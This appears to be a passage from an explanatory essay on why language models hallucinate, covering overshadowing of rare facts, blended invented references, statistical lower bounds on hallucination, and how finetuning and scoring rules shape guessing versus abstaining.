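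*R* alone doesn't show whether the model learned the rarer fact, because a model that never learned it (an encoding failure) might also give the common answer. The researchers got better evidence by trying a correction. They ran the model with and without the neglected words, then favoured answers that became more probable when those words were present. On a synthetic test set, correct answers rose from 21.6% to 49.5% in Mistral and from 20.8% to 46.8% in Llama. The correction doesn't retrain the model, so many of the rarer facts were probably already in the weights but overridden by more common ones. Some of the gain may come from ruling out the common answer.

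Overshadowing also affects references. When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", a paper by Yi Tay and others, it answered Kaplan, whose paper on scaling laws is more famous. Like a parent who calls a child by a sibling's name, the model gave a real competitor in place of the target.

Smith and colleagues offer another account of interference. A model has to store more facts than it has independent directions for, so the facts overlap. When the model retrieves one, it also picks up a little of the others:

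retrieved signal = the fact's own signal + overlap with other facts

A fact that appears often in training has a stronger signal, and a larger model has less overlap between stored facts. Smith and colleagues fitted a curve based on this idea to references from 16 models. Model size and the number of scholarly works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. However, the same pattern would appear if small models never stored the rarer papers, so it doesn't show that interference causes the errors.

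Larger models recalled references better in Smith and colleagues' paper, which measured overall accuracy, but showed more overshadowing in the other, where *R* compares two questions within a model that has learned the common answer. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a larger model could learn more rare facts in total and still be more likely to give the common answer when two statements are nearly identical.

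### Whether a blend shows retrieval

Niimi attributes some mixed references to interference between similar papers. In one example, GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" in *Communications of the ACM*. They published "Generative Adversarial Nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative Adversarial Networks" in that journal in 2020. Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into a false one. Niimi presents this as an analogy, and no experiment has tested it on references.

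A model could also produce such a blend by a simpler process, filling in each part with something typical of the topic, just as a list about bedtime suggests "sleep". Every common surname, title phrase and journal in a field belongs to some real paper, so a researcher who looks for a source for each part will usually find one. Smith and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen3 8B, which used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, with "Smith" appearing in all 24 topics. They acknowledge that their score cannot distinguish a damaged memory of a real paper from a chance resemblance to one.

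A model could also retrieve one work and fill in the missing details. Eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The model had clearly stored the author and title, but it could have produced the wrong years without drawing on a second source.

Two details from the same record are therefore better evidence than one. Take a field with 500 authors and 1,000 papers, each by three of them. The papers contain at most 3,000 pairs of co-authors, out of 124,750 possible pairs, so two names picked at random would have written a paper together no more than 2.4% of the time. (The figure would be higher if a few authors wrote most of the papers.)

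By this standard, the names are the strongest evidence in the marketing reference. Chitturi and Raghunathan appear next to each other, in the same order, in the author list of a real paper that is not about RFM analysis. The title also starts with the same four words as a real one, but this is weaker evidence because "RFM" was in the request. The journal is weak evidence because it suits the topic so well.

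Even the names do not show that the model retrieved the 2007 paper. It got both initials wrong, and it may have learned only that "Raghunathan" tends to follow "Chitturi". Niimi chose this reference as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

Details in a reference can also be consistent without coming from one record. The false Goodfellow reference gives volume 66 and the year 2023, but the real paper appeared in volume 63 in 2020. The journal publishes one volume a year, so volume 66 does match 2023. The model had apparently learned how the journal numbers its volumes and produced a volume and year that fit that pattern.

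These blends are also hard to classify as retrieval or selection failures, because a request for papers on a topic has many correct answers, and nobody can say which one the model failed to retrieve. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking who wrote a paper with a given title.

### A test with invented bibliographies

Researchers could collect an existing model's invented references on one narrow topic and count how many contain two details from the same real paper. They would then swap authors, titles and journals at random among those references and count again. Shuffling keeps each detail as common as before but breaks any links between details. If 30% of the original references contained such a pair and only 12% of the shuffled ones did, the model would be using stored links to produce some of the originals. The topic has to be narrow because authors specialise, so on a broad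 topic a name and a title could match just because both concern the same subject.

A controlled training experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could write two bibliographies of made-up papers that use the same surnames, title phrases, journals and page numbers equally often but combine them differently. They would train one copy of a model on each and ask both copies for papers on the same topics. If a model picks each part of a reference separately, the two copies should produce the same combinations at the same rates. If it merges stored records, each copy's made-up references should contain combinations from its own bibliography.

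Neighbouring details from the same paper would still be ambiguous evidence, because a model can learn that one surname follows another without storing the rest of the record. The most informative references would be those that take the first author and page numbers from one paper and the title between them from another. If these appeared more often in the model's output than in the shuffled references, the model would need to have kept a link to the first paper while writing the title of the second.

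## What a model produces when it has nothing stored

A mixed-up reference contains at least some parts the model could have stored. For other questions, the model has nothing specific to draw on. If the dictionary entry on Ingrid Aasheim had not been in the training text, the weights would hold neither her birthplace nor her birthday. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, would probably still give a town or a date.

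### Why prediction leads to invention

Training a base model minimises its loss, which for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a new training document states Aasheim's birthday. If the model has spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the date is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it has put 99.9% on a remark that the date is unknown and spread the other 0.1% evenly over the dates, its loss is about 12.8. Documents that bring up a birthday usually state it, so training favours spreading the probability over dates. An answer sampled from the model is then a specific date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

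### How often a base model errs

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this into a lower bound on errors. The bound depends on calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. In the simplest version of their result, with a probability of at least 99%,

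hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in those documents, divided by *n*. *F* is the number of facts of the relevant kind, and *H* is the number of plausible falsehoods.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". They replaced *M* with the *singleton rate*, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. Replies of "I don't know" don't count as answers. Again with a probability of at least 99%,

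error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question, which for birthdays is 364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to its more confident answers with how often real text gives those answers.

A collection of 1,000 statements about birthdays might mention 200 people once each and 40 famous people 20 times each. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who are mentioned only once. Here it is 200/1,000, or 20%, although those people make up 83% of everyone mentioned. If someone reads the statements in random order, the last one has a 20% chance of introducing a new person, because it does so only if that person appears nowhere else. The next statement from the same source should therefore also be about someone new about 20% of the time.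 This is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to estimate how much a sample has missed.

The predicted errors are therefore about people who never appeared in the training data. The bound would still apply even if a model memorised all 200 single mentions. The error rate also weights people by how often they come up, so one famous person counts for as much as 20 obscure ones.

A thousand statements are far too few for the formula itself, because the term with √*N* exceeds the singleton rate. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the lower limit on the error rate is 7.7% with a million examples and 18.9% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can get close to this limit, with an error rate of at most 20.0% for a billion examples.

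In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran simulations where they knew every true fact. Hallucinations rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations.

### What the bound leaves out

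Both versions assume that the training text contains no errors and that nobody could work out a missing fact from the others. Errors in the text would probably raise the model's error rate, but being able to infer missing facts would lower it. Aasheim's surname is good evidence of her country but not of her birthday, so a guess at her birthplace should be right more often than a guess at the date. Kalai and Vempala also assumed that each document states at most one fact.

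The bound explains invented references less well than invented birthdays, because most papers appear many times in training text, in reference lists, databases and their authors' CVs. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw no statistical reason for a model to invent titles and suggested that it might lack the capacity to store them all. The bound also doesn't cover retrieval failures.

Poor calibration alone doesn't prevent errors. A model that gave 1 January as the birthday of everyone it had never read about would be badly calibrated and still almost always wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identified a simpler condition for hallucination, which they call innovation and define as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and one that innovates will very probably hallucinate. More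 training data can't fix this while the model still innovates. The proof relies on all unseen statements being equally likely to be true, so it applies to birthdays but not to arithmetic, where a model can infer new truths from a rule.

A chatbot can escape the bound because developers train it further after pretraining. The formula gives no useful minimum for errors once the calibration error, δ, is large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and it is not calibrated in their sense. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses.

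Chatbots nevertheless keep guessing, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors. This shows that such tests reward guessing, but not how much of a model's guessing they cause.

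### Learning a default answer

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly how finetuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, affects a model's guesses. When an example concerns something the base model doesn't know, the model gains little from the question itself, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such examples tend to have. Kang and colleagues call the resulting answer a "blind guess" and expected the model to give it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

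Researchers finetuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions. For the first, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

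In an experiment with trivia questions, a question counted as unfamiliar if the base model got more than 6 of 12 attempts wrong. A model finetuned on the true answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model finetuned to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model saw just as many "I don't know" examples, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity, and its tendency to abstain did not depend on how familiar the question was. The second model therefore learned its default reply to unfamiliar questions from the unfamiliar examples, not simply from how often it had seen "I don't know".

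Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess on a four-option question scored −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed at random when abstaining also lost 3 points, and increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for it. This supports the argument about benchmarks, since changing only the scoring changed what the model did when it had no answer.

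They then applied the idea to longer texts. They trained a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, so that it gave low scores to unfamiliar claims. The table shows the share of true facts in each finetuned model's text.

| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on Wikipedia sentences | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
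| Plus reinforcement learning, cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the cautious reward model produced at least as many true facts as the one that was only finetuned, so its score did not improve just because it wrote less.

These experiments don't isolate cases where nothing was stored. A base model can fail 7 of 12 attempts at a question because it can't retrieve the answer or because a competing answer is stronger. The difference probably matters, since Cheang and colleagues' refusal training was much less effective on errors driven by the person's name than on other errors. A default reply seems to replace an unsupported guess more easily than it replaces a strong wrong association.

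### What the inventions contain

Guessing blindly among four letters is simple, but a question about a birthplace needs a town, which the model can guess from what usually goes with the question and the name. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50% of the Norwegians in the training text were born in Oslo, 30% in Bergen and 20% in Molde. A calibrated model with no record of Aasheim would say Oslo in half of its samples and Molde in a fifth. Across many such people, sampled answers would be right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), and greedy decoding, which would always produce Oslo, would be right 50% of the time.

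Some results described earlier look like defaults of this kind. GPT-2 XL gave stable answers about invented people, and Qwen3 8B cited an author named "Smith" on every topic. But a default surname doesn't prove that a reference had no stored source, because the model may have combined the surname with a title it partly recalled.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) noticed that many invented titles simply put "A survey on" before the requested topic and many others combined existing titles, though they did not count either type. A model can produce a survey title from the request and a common phrase alone, so survey titles are more plausibly made without recalling any specific title than combinations are.

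Web archives can help show whether a model invented an address, without relying on resemblance. A model that takes addresses from memory or from search results should sometimes give the address of a real page that has since gone offline. In the study by Rao and colleagues, about 60% of the dead addresses from two Claude models had an archived copy. Four OpenAI models with web search gave roughly 110 dead addresses between them, and none had an archived copy. Those models probably constructed the addresses, perhaps from the usual pattern of a site's links.

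To measure defaults for people, researchers could ask a model for the birthdays of 10,000 invented people. If the answers were spread evenly over the year, each date would come up about 27 times, so a count of 500 for 1 January would show that it is a default. Researchers could also ask for birthplaces and compare the answers for Norwegian and Polish names to see how much the name affects the guess. The same counts could be used to estimate how often the model would be right about real people by chance.

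### Whether the same answer returns

Some researchers treat variation between samples as the sign of an invented answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without enough knowledge, which makes answers arbitrary or inconsistent when someone repeats the question.

To test this on references, Agrawal and colleagues had six models suggest five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each exact title. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models between 59.6% and 76.7%. They then asked each model in three separate sessions who had written each work, and had the same model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. For one title, the answers included Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

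GPT-4's author lists tended to agree for real titles and vary for invented ones. Overlap between the lists separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.878, and asking GPT-4 directly whether the work existed did equally well (0.887). For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, overlap worked better than the direct question, but neither method worked well for the smaller models.

GPT-4 named consistent authors for some invented titles. In all three sessions, it attributed the invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. In two of three sessions, it attributed another invented title, which began with "Exploratory Data Analysis", to John Tukey, who wrote a classic book with that name. GPT-4 had evidently stored these authors with different titles. Naming the same authors across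 sessions therefore reflects real retrieval, but it doesn't show that the cited work exists.

Samples can also agree without such a neighbour, because the model has a default answer. In the example with three Norwegian towns, two samples would match 38% of the time and three samples 16% of the time, although the model knows nothing about Aasheim's birthplace. If it guessed evenly among 365 birthdays, two samples would match only 0.3% of the time. Agreement on a full list of authors is therefore much stronger evidence that the model has stored something than agreement on a year or a country, because there are far more possible lists.

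Invented package names often came back in all ten of Spracklen and colleagues' reruns, which shows how strong a default can be. Naser found that repeated citations were mostly real, so repetition can help in deciding which references to check first, but it doesn't prove that a particular answer came from memory.

Variation doesn't prove invention either. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a real title without having stored its authors, in which case it will guess them afresh each time. Kalai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also removed some correct ones. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, and others stored answers that the model retrieved only some of the time.

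A better test would compare how often a model repeats an answer about one subject with how often it gives the same answer about similar subjects. If it answers "Oslo" in 18 of 20 samples about Aasheim and about as often for invented botanists with Norwegian names, the repetition comes from the default. If it answers "Moss" in 18 of 20 samples about Aasheim but almost never for the invented botanists, something about her name is producing the answer. Even then, the model may have stored where she taught instead of where she was born.

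### Fillers and habits

Butterworth proposed a filler device for K.C. that would also produce errors with no target, though later studies of aphasia make such a device less likely. The device's output would follow the sound rules of English, just as an invented birthplace fits the question. But it would pick sounds almost at random within those rules, whereas a calibrated model with no information favours common answers.

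Habit confabulations also follow frequency, but a patient who reports a routine draws on his own past, while a model asked about Aasheim draws on training text about other people. In both cases the answer can be plausible, and sometimes correct, without any record of the event or person. The answer can also recur if the question brings up the same routine or default each time.

Kang and colleagues' "I don't know" examples led Llama 2 to invent fewer answers without teaching it the missing facts. Similarly, some patients with jargon aphasia come to leave silent gaps instead of inventing words.
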